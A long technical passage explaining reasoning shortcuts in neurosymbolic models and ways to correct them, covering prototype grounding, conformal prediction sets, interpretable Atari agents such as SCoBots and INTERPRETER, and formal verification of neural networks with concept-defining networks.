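Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rule, the range of training examples, the training objective, and the range of mappings the network can learn. Making a network process each object separately reduces the range of mappings, and this removed every shortcut in the 2023 experiments with complete data. The method is harder to apply to street scenes, where another system must first find the objects and may make mistakes.

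The rule becomes more informative if the network learns several tasks that use the same concepts. For example, developers could train the driving model on both the ordinary rule and the ambulance's emergency rule. A frame with a pedestrian would then carry the label "stop" even in an emergency, and a network that reported only a red light would get it wrong.

The choice of training tasks affects which wrongly learned concepts can be ruled out. The digit adder was trained on two pairs, a 4 and a 5, and a 3 and a 2. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the product as a second label. The labels for the first pair are then 9 and 20, which only the digits 4 and 5 can produce, and those for the second are 5 and 6, which only 3 and 2 can produce. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets every label right, because neither sums nor products depend on order. The survey's conclusion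 that only the correct reading is left is therefore mistaken. A further label for whether the left digit is larger would rule out this swap.

The main drawback of multi-task training is that every extra task needs its own labels. No general method exists for finding tasks that remove all the shortcuts. The survey's overview of experiments lists multi-task training as successful on digit arithmetic but gives no results for driving or for patterns of shapes.

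Developers can also edit the rule without collecting new labels. Marconato and colleagues propose adding to the driving rule the condition that a red light and a green light never appear together. If a frame shows a green light and a pedestrian, a network that reports the pedestrian as a red light would then break the rule.

However, the network can still satisfy the new rule by failing to report the green light, since the answer is "stop" anyway. The rule leaves six valid combinations of concepts, one for "go" and five for "stop". By the counting formula from the driving example, an unrestricted extractor then has 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 shortcuts, compared with 823,542 before. The added rule may also be false at junctions where different lanes have different signals. In other tasks, such as addition, the rule cannot be edited because changing it would change the task. The survey lists no benchmark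 results for rule editing, so the method's practical value is unknown.

### Changing the training objective

The most direct correction is to label some concepts and penalise the network for getting them wrong. In the worst case this requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations and still misread the others. The full driving task has 21 yes/no concepts, so there are about two million combinations.

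Some methods avoid the expense of concept labels by changing the training objective. In reconstruction, a second network redraws the input from the concepts the extractor reports. If the extractor reads both 3 and 5 as 4, the second network has no information about which to draw, so merging digits increases the training loss. Swapping digits does not increase it, because each reported digit still corresponds to one kind of picture. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, which contain far more than the named concepts. Entropy maximisation is simpler and rewards the network for using all the concepts about equally often over a batch of examples, but it does not favour the correct meanings.

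*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares these methods with its own prototype-based method on MNIST-EvenOdd, the digit task with only 16 training pairs. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

| Correction | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy maximisation | 1 | 1 | 55 |
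| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| All three of these | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The poor results for labelling are surprising, because no wrong reading of the even digits fits both the sums and the labels. Once the network reads 4 correctly, the training sums 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 determine the readings of 6 and 8, and 0 + 6 and 2 + 8 then determine those of 0 and 2. Yet DeepProbLog scored 1, so its training must have ended at a solution that fitted either the sums or the labels imperfectly. A correction that removes every shortcut in theory may therefore still fail in practice, because gradient descent does not always find the best solution.

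Prototypes give the network an example of what each concept looks like. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and the probability of each concept depends on how close a new image lies to its prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − μ_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − μ_c′‖²).

Here z is the point for image x, μ_c is the prototype for concept c, and the sum runs over all competing concepts c′. With only two prototypes, at squared distances of 1 and 3 from z, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

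Training still uses the sums, but each correction now depends partly on which prototypes the image already resembles. If a picture of a 4 lies near the labelled 4, an error in the sum pulls it less strongly towards distant prototypes, even if one of them would also give the right sum. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that if the points form separate clusters, one labelled example per concept leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every occurrence of those concepts. They do not prove that training will produce such clusters.

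The assumption seems to hold for digits and for Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, where prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 25 to 94. An ordinary network pretrained on the labelled images and altered copies of them scored 91 on Kand-Logic, so most of that gain came from the labels. On the digit task the same pretraining reached only 55, and prototypes made a real difference. However, every concept needs a labelled example. The Kand-Logic score fell to 65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 42 when two had none.

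Driving was much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 frames for all 21 concepts, but DeepProbLog's concept score rose only from 8 to 16, and results varied widely between runs. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used more of the concepts, but it still applied most of them badly. The score in the 2023 experiments was 39.4 without prototypes, which suggests that the two set-ups differ too much for direct comparison. The result was probably weak partly because a street scene contains many objects at once, which makes it harder for concepts to form separate clusters.

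*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) addresses another drawback of the method, the need for developers to design a training objective for each task. This version stores a list of valid solutions. If two images have the sum 10, there are nine possible digit pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). It uses the prototypes to score these candidates by how well they match the images, and training moves the network's output towards the best ones. On MNIST-EvenOdd this reached 96% digit accuracy, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the valid solutions without prototypes. Training also took up to half as long per pass through the data as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's version. The tests covered only digits, small sudoku boards and coloured shapes, so the difficulty with real street scenes remains.

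### Encoding the rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the rules act on the network during training. They give every basic statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", its own truth value between 0 and 1. Each row of a matrix represents a rule and marks the statements it depends on. If a rule has n conditions with truth values w₁ to wₙ, the calculation gives the conditions together the value

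max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

Two conditions with values of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.7, while two with values of 0.5 give 0. Some rules describe forbidden situations, and training penalises the network when the conditions of such a rule hold. Takemura and Inoue argue that this links each violation to particular outputs and makes it harder to satisfy a rule with half-true answers.

One test removes the label from every 6 and provides a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and two other systems recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, an older system, recognised 97.7%. When the 9s were unlabelled instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of them and DeepStochLog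 96.2%.

Another test reuses the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't determine the values of 2, 3 and 4. Two wrong readings also fit these sums, and both misread every 2, 3 and 4. The matrix method scored 41.1%. The five digits appear in roughly equal numbers, so a network that read only the 0s and 1s correctly would score about 40%. The network had therefore probably learned a shortcut.

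Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The matrix method then rose to 68.3%, while NeurASP, a system from 2020, reached 97.4%. With 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well, both exceeded 99%. The matrix method was thus slower than NeurASP to benefit from the extra sums. This fits a 2023 warning by Marconato and colleagues that replacing strict logic with degrees of truth usually preserves the wrong solutions along with the right one.

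DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout, even when only the correct reading of the digits fitted the sums. A shortcut cannot explain that failure, so the comparison partly reflects how easily each system trains. All the tests use images of single digits, and Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the results may not carry over to more complex tasks. The method needs no concept labels, but its best results depended on more informative sums.

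### Making the model uncertain

When none of these corrections is practical, a model can at least assign low confidence to the concepts it cannot tell apart. Most neurosymbolic models are instead very confident even in badly grounded concepts, partly because they usually predict each concept independently. Suppose the images show a 1 and a 0, and the label is their XOR, which is 1. The label cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), so each should have a probability of one half. If a network treats the bits independently and gives each a 50% chance of being 1, it also gives (1, 1) and (0, 0) a probability of one quarter each, and both contradict the label. Training therefore favours a confident choice between the two valid readings, even though the data does not support one over the other.

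A method called bears, which Marconato and colleagues describe in their survey, avoids this by averaging the outputs of an ensemble of 5 to 10 networks. An extra term in the training objective rewards the networks for learning different concepts while still giving the right answers. Their outputs then differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights. Bears requires training and running several networks, while NeSyDM, a more recent method, needs only one. NeSyDM starts with all concepts blank and fills them in over several steps, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. It matches or improves on bears in tests of how well confidence reflects accuracy.

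Neither method corrects the concepts, but people can use the uncertainty to decide which ones to label first. In experiments with the BEARS method, labelling the most uncertain concepts addressed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's confidence.

Probabilities can be hard for users to interpret, so *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* proposes giving them a list of plausible answers instead. The method builds on conformal prediction. Developers run the model on calibration examples with known answers and record the probability it assigned to each correct answer. They then choose a cut-off that would have kept the correct answer for about 90% of these examples. For a new input, the list contains every answer that passes the cut-off. It includes the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided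 new inputs resemble the calibration examples.

The method lists possible combinations of concepts and possible final answers, then uses the rule to compare the two lists. It drops any combination that leads to none of the listed answers and any answer that no listed combination can produce. If the rule is correct and each original list contains the correct entry 90% of the time, each shortened list still contains it at least 80% of the time.

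On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's best guess at both digits was right only 13% of the time, and its list of concepts had to include all 100 digit pairs to reach the required coverage. Comparing this list with the list of sums cut it to about 12 pairs on average, and the right pair was among them 90% of the time. Because the original list excluded nothing, the remaining pairs are all those that add up to one of the listed sums, so they give the user no information about the digits beyond their sum. The shorter list accurately reflects what the model had learned and is far less misleading than a confident wrong guess.

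The lists were more useful for chest X-rays. The model's single best guess at all the concepts was right 47% of the time, while a list averaging 2.9 combinations included the right one 83% of the time. The method requires calibration examples with concept labels, which developers could otherwise use to train the network. Its guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, and listing combinations becomes impractical for tasks as large as the full driving task.

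### Letting a pretrained model supply the concepts

Based on the leaf study, Stein and colleagues make the more radical proposal that developers stop training networks through the program and instead prompt a foundation model (a large model pretrained on very broad data) to identify the concepts. The program then reasons over them as before. Such a model has learned what words like "smooth" and "oval" mean from a vast range of images and text, so a quirk in one decision tree cannot change those meanings.

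Errors are also easier to notice when the concepts come from a prompted model. Training a model through a program tends to preserve wrong concepts that happen to give right answers. A prompted model hasn't been trained this way, so its mistakes are more likely to produce a wrong answer, which a developer can trace through the program. In one example, the program answered "rubber" when asked what a cylinder was made of, and the intermediate concepts showed that Gemini had mistaken metal for rubber.

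The best prompted model did better than Scallop on two tasks and worse on two. It answered 90% of questions about pictures of simple objects correctly, compared with Scallop's 75%, and 79% of questions about family relationships, compared with 40%. Scallop was more accurate at adding five handwritten digits (97.5% to 86.0%) and at naming leaves (81.1% to 50.9%). Adding faint noise to the leaf images lowered Scallop's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the prompted model's by 6. The prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

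The main objection is that a foundation model's concepts can be wrong too. Marconato and colleagues think broad pretraining may reduce shortcuts, because it resembles training on many tasks with some concept labels. But they cite studies in which foundation models failed to identify basic visual concepts, and they warn that using such models to label training data could add substantial noise. The leaf study does not settle the matter, because its participants judged only whether Scallop was right. Rejecting Scallop's answer does not establish that Gemini's was correct, especially when there were four or more options.

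The proposal therefore replaces the work of training with the work of checking. Developers would still need people to label a sample of images and compare the labels with the model's output for each feature. They should also let the model decline to answer. The prompt in the leaf study told the models to choose the best option if they were unsure, so they had to name a texture even when the photograph did not show one. With "cannot tell" as an option, the program could return every species that matched the visible features.

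## A Pong player that watched its opponent instead of the ball

In the driving and leaf examples, people wrote the program and training produced the wrong concepts. A system can also have accurate concepts but learn to base its decisions on the wrong ones. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in Pong, an Atari video game that resembles table tennis. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the computer controls the left-hand one. A game ends when one side has 21 points. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

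Researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward, here points. The resulting policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Delfosse and colleagues trained deep agents, neural networks that choose actions directly from the pixels. These agents scored 16.4 on average, compared with a human reference score of 14.6 and −20.7 for random moves.

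Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice, also made the agents look sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random moves. The agents failed even to catch the ball, which was still visible.

### Why the opponent's position was enough

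The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every tenth frame, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's is therefore almost always lined up with the ball too, and it earns nearly the same reward as one that follows the ball. The points scored in training did not distinguish these two policies, just as the "stop" labels did not distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

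The importance maps didn't reveal the problem because they show which objects matter but not how the network uses them. A good player might well look at the opponent to decide where to aim. The maps would look much the same if the network instead used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is.

### How a SCoBot chooses a move

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem in agents of their own design, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A SCoBot processes the screen in stages:

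s → Ω → Γ → a.

An object extractor turns the latest frames, s, into a list of objects, Ω, with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour. Functions written by people then compute relations between the objects, Γ, such as distance and speed. For example, if the agent's paddle is at height 100 and the ball is at 120, the vertical distance is 20 pixels. If the ball was at 114 a frame earlier, its vertical speed is 6 pixels per frame. An action selector uses these numbers to choose the action, a.

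During training, the action selector is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. The researchers then use a method called VIPER to distil it into a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that ends in an action. VIPER first fits a tree to examples of the network's choices. That tree plays the game, the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation the tree reaches, and a new tree is trained on all the examples so far. VIPER repeats these steps because a small mistake by the tree can lead to situations that never came up in the network's own games. It also gives more weight to situations where a bad move would greatly hurt the score.

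The finished SCoBot uses the tree to play, so the tree's readable rules determine its moves, although they are only a surrogate for the trained network.

### Finding the opponent in the tree

A reader can explain a move by following the tests that led to it. In Skiing, for example, a SCoBot steered right because its horizontal distance from the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a reasonable way to aim for the gap between two flags. In Pong, the tests leading to a move compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This prompted the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent moves.

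The tree alone is weaker evidence about the network. The ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at similar heights, so a tree that used the opponent's height could closely imitate a network that followed the ball. Little in the fitting procedure favors one height over the other. Hiding the opponent is a better test, since an agent that follows the ball should still be able to return it. The SCoBots failed this test as badly as the deep agents.

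A second test keeps the opponent visible but makes its position uninformative. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, includes a "lazy enemy" version of Pong. While the ball travels towards the agent, the software holds the opponent at the height where it last hit the ball. The opponent moves again once the agent returns the ball. This should not make the game harder for a player who watches the ball.

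In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents trained with several standard methods. They also tested people who had practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes.

| Player | Ordinary opponent | Opponent standing still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
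| PPO, with everything but the objects masked out | 18 | 12 |
| People | −15 | −12 |

The people were poor players, but the opponent was no harder for them to play against when it stood still. DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing heavily. An unfamiliar scene can confuse a network for many reasons, so these scores alone do not prove that the agents were using the opponent to locate the ball, but the SCoBot's tree and the near-perfect correlation make that the most likely explanation. IMPALA and the agent trained on masked images also show that a network can avoid most of the drop in score without being readable.

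### Removing a concept or rewarding another

The simplest correction is to remove the opponent from the list of objects and retrain. SCoBots trained this way scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that could use the opponent's position. They also kept playing well when the opponent was hidden, which was inevitable because their input did not change. The ordinary score is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where its opponent is. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it can do so by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

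People can also keep all the concepts and write an extra reward in terms of them:

R = Σ α_g · g.

Here g is the value of a relation, and α_g is a weight that a person chooses for it. To encourage an agent to follow the ball, a person can set g to the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball and give it a negative weight. With a weight of −0.01, a distance of 20 pixels would lower the reward by 0.2. Delfosse and colleagues observed that agents trained with a reward for staying level with the ball did not rely on the opponent. The extra reward also made winning shots more frequent early in training, from about one every 2,200 steps for an untrained agent to about one every 820.

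Kangaroo needed an added reward because the game's own points encourage the wrong behaviour. The player is a mother kangaroo meant to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than reaching him. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing a concept would not fix this, because the agents are doing what earns the most points. Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward for moving in the correct direction along each floor and for moving up.

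| Agent in Kangaroo | Game score | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| Deep agent | 790 | No |
| SCoBot without guidance | 2,777 | No |
| SCoBot with guidance | 4,050 | Yes |

The human reference score is 3,035, so the unguided SCoBot would look almost as good as a person if judged by points alone, even though it never rescued the joey.

A reward written in readable concepts can still be wrong. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two nearest flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, it scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 for unguided SCoBots and −4,336 for people. Guidance can also remove useful concepts. In Boxing, the guided version lacked several, including the objects' previous positions, and scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 without guidance.

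### What people had to supply

In the main tests, SCoBots did not have to learn to recognise objects, because *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory, supplied the positions. Delfosse and colleagues call this extraction "quasi-perfect", but *OCAtari*'s own figures for Pong vary by object. In games played by a DQN agent, 76.0% of the tool's ball detections were correct, compared with 92.8% for the opponent's paddle and 100% for the agent's. The positions are still much better than most systems could get from raw images, so the tests largely avoid the grounding failures seen in the driving model.

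The researchers imitated a weaker extractor by making it miss objects 5% of the time and shifting positions by random amounts, typically about 3 pixels. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents used neural networks to choose actions, so the test does not show how well the trees cope with such errors. Random noise also differs from the systematic errors of a reasoning shortcut.

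People also chose the relations. A tree usually tests one number at a time, so it cannot directly test whether the paddle is above the ball unless someone supplies the distance between them. Without that distance, it needs many separate tests on the two heights. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, performance fell in six of nine games for the trees but in only one for the neural versions, which could compute the relations internally. Some games also need other kinds of concepts, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, which a list of moving objects omits.

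Distillation can also change how an agent behaves. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Even with 64 nodes, their trees could not match the original network in Tennis or in controlling a simulated walking robot. In such cases, a reader learns what the tree will do but has to be careful when drawing conclusions about the network.

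### Editing the policy by hand

INTERPRETER, a method from Kohler and colleagues, produces decision trees that can test the difference between two values, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball, and then converts the trees into short Python programs. No one has to choose in advance which values to compare, because the method considers the difference between every pair. It discards values that never change, which reduces the number of possible tests.

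One of its programs scored 15.5 in Pong with only six if-statements. Most of them use the ball's position, but one uses the height of the opponent's paddle when the ball is towards the opponent's side. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that line. The edited program played as well as before against the ordinary opponent and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still. Unlike the correction to the SCoBots, this edit required no retraining.

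They also edited a program for Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine. According to the manual, the player should rescue as many divers as possible, but the game awards points for killing enemies, and the original agent rarely brought divers to the surface. They added a first line that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%, though this is an easier goal than saving as many as possible.

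Such edits are practical only if people can follow the program. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare four kinds of policy for Pong:

- INSIGHT calculates a value for each action from polynomial equations with dozens of terms.
- SCoBots were represented by a long set of if-then rules from an earlier version, instead of a decision tree.
- NUDGE uses nine weighted logical rules, such as moving up when the ball is above the paddle and travelling right.
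- INTERPRETER uses the short Python program.

Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, follow how the policy used them, check that it chose actions for the right reasons, and correct it. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings, followed by NUDGE.

The ratings measure how well participants thought they understood the policies. The questionnaire did not ask them to predict a move or find a fault, although all four policies used the opponent's position, which would have made an obvious test. The policies also differed greatly in length, so it is hard to tell whether participants preferred Python or just the shorter text. Because the participants were all specialists, the results may not apply to other users. Still, the study supports the conclusion that a policy made up entirely of named concepts and explicit rules can be too long to follow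 comfortably.

### Small changes in other games

The problem extends beyond Pong. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them meant to be as easy as the originals or easier. About 130 people also played the original and one altered version of 15 of the games. People did better on the altered version in 13 games, while the deep agents usually did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of these agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

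SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, at 20%. They and the other object-based agents coped well with changes of colour, as expected, since their decisions don't depend on it. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. One version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, leaving the mother a safe route to her joey. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, but PPO's fell from 13,525 to zero and every object-based agent also scored zero, because these agents had learned to earn points by punching monkeys.

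SCoBots differ from deep agents both in the information they receive and in having readable policies, so their smaller drop does not show that readability helped. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the information alone by training the same type of neural network separately on two descriptions of each scene. One gave the objects' positions on the screen, and the other gave their positions relative to an important object, usually the player. On altered Atari games, the networks trained on screen positions lost 30% of their score, while those trained on relative positions lost 4%.

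Neither network was readable, so well-chosen relations can make an agent more robust without making it easier to inspect. In a simple game of tag, Derstroff and colleagues found that the gains depended on choosing a reference object relevant to the agent's decisions. Relative positions would not necessarily have prevented the original mistake in Pong, since the SCoBot's faulty rule used the distance between two paddles. The readable tree let people notice that mistake and decide what to change.

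Agents can also learn their own concepts, so people don't have to choose them, but learned concepts are harder to interpret. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns each position to a learned concept before choosing a move, with no measurable loss of performance. The agent won every game against GnuGo, an established Go program. The researchers then replaced its moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active. The win rate fell to 51.8% for concept C16, which covered 15.4% of positions, but fell by only 9.4 percentage points for C47, which covered 33.0%. The test identifies the positions where the agent's choices matter most, but a person still has to work out what those positions have in common.

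## Proving properties stated in learned concepts

Hiding the opponent in Pong revealed a fault, but only in the games that the researchers ran. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. However, people must first write the property as a formula, which is hard for a requirement such as "the car brakes whenever there is a stop sign". The network receives a grid of pixel values. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly the grids that show a stop sign, at any distance or angle and in any light, which is why people train networks to recognise signs.

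Researchers have therefore mostly verified properties that need no such concept. One is robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. Another is a form of fairness in which a network gives the same answer for any two people whose data differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second network to define the concept. Let f be the driving network and g a network trained only to say whether an image contains a stop sign. The property is then:

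if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = brake, for every image x in a stated range.

The range might be all possible images, or only those close to a given photograph. Both networks are known mathematical functions, so the statement is exact even though nobody has defined a stop sign mathematically. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as references.

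### How a network becomes a set of constraints

To prove the property, a solver searches for a counterexample, an image for which g reports a sign and f does not brake. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. The solver needs both networks as constraints, which it gets by describing each neuron separately. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum Y of its inputs and outputs a value X:

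X equals Y if Y > 0 and 0 if Y ≤ 0, where Y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A small example uses an "image" with a single pixel, whose brightness x lies between 0 and 1, and two networks with one neuron each. The sign network computes 2x − 1 and reports a sign if its output is above zero. The driving network computes 5x − 2 and brakes if its output is above zero. A counterexample would need 2x − 1 > 0 and 5x − 2 ≤ 0, so x would have to be above 0.5 and no higher than 0.4. No such x exists, which proves that the driving network brakes whenever the sign network reports a sign. If the driving network computed 5x − 3 instead, it would brake only when x was above 0.6, and the solver could return x = 0.55 as a counterexample.

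In a larger network, each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and every neuron adds a choice between two cases. Sixty neurons allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks, can rule out many combinations at once, but its running time can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

### What the solver proved

Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to handle several networks at once. They did not test a driving network, and their closest experiment used networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs. For each of ten classes, they trained a second network to detect only that class, then checked whether the classifier always chose that class when the detector reported it. They also tested whether classifiers were confident about realistic images, and whether two networks of different designs always gave nearly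 the same output.

| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier agrees with the detector | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved |
| Classifier is confident about realistic images | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same output | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

There were 2,200 verification tasks, each with a limit of 30 minutes on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The networks were tiny. In the first digit test, the classifier and the detector had 30 hidden neurons each. For traffic signs, the classifier had 36 and the detector had 15. The researchers also shrank the traffic sign images to 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the many counterexamples are unsurprising.

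In the published version of their paper, Xie and colleagues say that the proof for traffic signs, which looks like the main success, was probably vacuous. They believe the images were so small that the detector never reported its sign. A proof that the earlier driving model stops whenever it reports a pedestrian would be vacuous in the same way, because that model never reports one. Developers can guard against this by first using the solver to find at least one image in the range for which g outputs yes, and by testing g on pictures of real signs.

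When the solver could choose any image, the counterexamples it found for digits were often random noise, and none looked like a digit from the dataset. Xie and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which usually reproduces unfamiliar images poorly. Restricting the search to images that the autoencoder reproduced well gave counterexamples that looked much more like digits and so were more useful to a developer looking for faults. With this restriction, however, another network determines which images count as realistic.

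### When the proof applies to real signs

Even a proof that is not vacuous applies to whatever g labels a stop sign, whether or not it is one. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) defines a system as symbol correct on an input if its neural part produces the symbols that correctly describe that input. For example, the rule of the digit adder implies that the sum is at least as large as either digit the network outputs. This is guaranteed for the handwritten digits only if the system is symbol correct on them.

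For the stop sign, let α(x) be the correct answer to whether image x shows one. A proof about real signs then needs two steps:

α(x) = yes ⇒ g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = brake.

The solver proves the second step. The first step requires g to report every real sign in the stated range, which is a slightly weaker condition than full symbol correctness. If g also reports signs that are not there, the conclusion still holds, but the property is harder to prove because f must brake for the false alarms too. Missed signs are more serious because the proof does not cover them, and f may fail on the same images if the two networks learned from similar data.

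A solver cannot prove the first step, because there is no formula for α. Bembenek and Murray show that training on final answers alone cannot guarantee symbol correctness in general, for the same reason that the earlier driving model could confuse pedestrians with red lights. Because g learns from images labelled as showing a stop sign or not, that result does not apply to it, and developers can estimate how often it misses a sign. If g recognises all of 1,000 randomly chosen signs, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of signs under the same conditions. So the assurance about real signs is partly statistical, however rigorous the second step is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for systems such as autonomous vehicles, cites recent work that uses conformal methods to bound perception errors for verification.

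### Earlier proofs about trees and control programs

Earlier researchers avoided this problem by giving their programs exact positions or sensor readings instead of images. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the method that produced the SCoBots' decision trees, mainly to obtain policies that a solver could verify.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a simplified Pong in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. A trained network played perfectly, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER distilled from it. To prove that the tree could never lose, they assumed that the ball always moves vertically by at least one unit per step. On a screen 20 units high, a ball that starts in the top half should then return there within 40 steps. If the tree never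 misses during any such round trip, it never loses, because each trip ends with the ball back in the top half, where the next one starts.

The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in such positions or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, and each check took just under five seconds.

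The proof covers the repaired tree but not the network it was distilled from, so the guarantee holds only if the tree plays instead of the network. Distillation had introduced a fault, because the original tree failed in a position where the network did not. Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network failed in other positions.

Trees were also much faster to check than neural networks. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the positions and speeds could change before a 769-node tree chose a different move. The measurement took under three seconds for each of five situations. For a neural network, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree always wins at Atari Pong, because they had no mathematical model of how the game behaves.

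*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) distilled a network into a short program instead of a tree. The method, PIRL, produced a program that controls a simulated racing car's acceleration using only two of 29 sensors. The program sets the target engine-speed reading to 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise. The programs performed worse than the neural driver, but they drove more smoothly and handled tracks they had not seen in training better.

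*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which continued this work, includes a proof about one of its driving programs. If the engine-speed reading changes by less than 0.003 in total over six steps, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. This limits how abruptly the program can react, but proving that the car stays on the track would also require a model of the car and the track.

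*MAVIPER* (2022) adapted VIPER to games with several agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. Kohler and colleagues point out that a large VIPER tree can be verifiable but too deep for a person to follow.

### Rules about uncertain concepts

More recent work returns to camera images and allows for the uncertainty in a network's concepts. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, use one network to detect red lights and cars directly in front, and another to choose between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the networks' outputs satisfy it is

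p = p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front)).

If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, then p = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if p stays above 0.5 whenever no pixel value changes by more than ε.

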